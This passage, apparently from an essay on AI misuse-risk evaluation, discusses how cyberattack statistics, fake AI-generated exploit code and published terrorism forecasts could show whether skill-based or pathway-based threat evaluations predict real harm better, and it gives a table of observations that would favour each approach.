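In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the head of the NCSC had warned on November 3 of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, and that experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise to September.

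Victims may have taken weeks to notice and report attacks, so the increase may already have begun when officials said they couldn't see it. The earlier statements may also have been about exploitation of newly found flaws, and the later one about incidents of every kind. Either way, a researcher scoring forecasts in October would probably have reached the wrong answer.

It is also getting harder to tell whether attackers used AI. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers used its service. When someone runs an open model on their own computers, no company has a log, and investigators have to infer the use of AI from the intruder's speed or habits. Noisy agents are easier to recognise, so the current record probably overrepresents them. If attackers switch to quieter tools, as the NCSC warns they might, the danger could grow even as the number of recorded AI-assisted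 attacks falls.

Counts of public exploit code are a misleading substitute for data on real attacks. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public pieces of supposed exploit code and analysis, already 87% of its total for 2025. But Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and that the most common reason reviewers reject a submission is that it contains no exploit code.

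Official statistics help show who carries out attacks. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on British critical infrastructure over the past year, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. A test of how much a model helps novices would therefore leave out the attackers behind most of these attacks. It might still be the right test if the worry is that novices will start attacking these targets too.

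### Why biology is different

Biology has no comparable record, mainly because there have been so few biological attacks. Groups plan them in secret, governments may classify what they learn, and nobody would wait for a catastrophe to find out which evaluation was better.

The absence of attacks is also surprisingly uninformative. Suppose that the two arrangements led forecasters to the two yearly risks of a major human-caused epidemic from the survey by Williams and colleagues, 0.3% and 1.5%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be

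0.997¹⁰ ≈ 97% and 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 86%

A quiet decade would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.13, even though the estimates differ fivefold.

Researchers have to check evaluations against intermediate outcomes instead of real attacks. Laboratory trials are the best available, because forecasters can predict how many novices will pass a stage and then compare their predictions with the results. Active Site's trial provided one such check. Court cases and foiled plots could show who has attempted an attack and where they got stuck, though they cover only people who were caught. Developers' records of blocked requests could show what people ask for, but most people who ask an alarming question probably don't plan to act on it. None of these measures the whole pathway, but each could show that an evaluator had chosen the wrong actor or bottleneck.

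Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. These predictions are about a harm pathway because they concern the choices that lead up to an attack as well as what a model can do.

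Publishing the predictions in advance is better than explaining an attack afterwards, but they will be hard to use as a test of evaluations. They concern the first major attack, so most of the scoring must wait until one happens. Nine correct predictions about one event would also be much less convincing than nine about separate events. People would have to agree that the attack was major and that AI had made it possible. If the first case is a cyberattack, we may learn little from it about biology.

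### Which observations would favour each arrangement?

An observation can favour one arrangement only if the two would have led to different forecasts.

| Observation | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Attacks rise soon after scores on single tasks, among many kinds of attacker, while access and defences stay the same | Skill arrangement |
| A skill that evaluators were already tracking leads to a harm that nobody had included in a threat model | Skill arrangement |
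| Scores rise but harm doesn't, until models get past a stage that evaluators had named as the bottleneck | Pathway arrangement |
| The attackers, methods and targets match a threat model written beforehand | Pathway arrangement |
| Attacks rise while both kinds of result are improving | Fits both |

The marked rise in attacks in autumn 2026 belongs in the last row. By then, models had improved on both single tasks and simulated networks, so an evaluator using either kind of test could have expected more attacks.

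The months around the end of 2025 are more useful because results on single tasks and multi-stage attacks differed so much. If single-task scores had been a good guide, attacks might have surged then. Anthropic reported one striking campaign, but by September 2026 nobody had observed a general rise to match the record number of patches. This slightly favours grouping by pathway. But attacks didn't surge in April either, when a model first completed a simulated network attack. They rose when capable models became cheap and easy for attackers to obtain. A threat model can include that kind of access, but a cyber range doesn't measure it, so the delay supports considering attackers' circumstances more than it supports any particular test.

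New forecasts will offer another chance to compare. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* records that in June 2026 the head of the NCSC said attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" by 2028. That would be difficult to score, because nobody has defined "at scale". In a clearer forecast from November, the agency considers it highly likely that by 2028 someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. This forecast specifies a method, a target and a date, so evaluators from both camps could publish their own probabilities now, along with the test results behind them.
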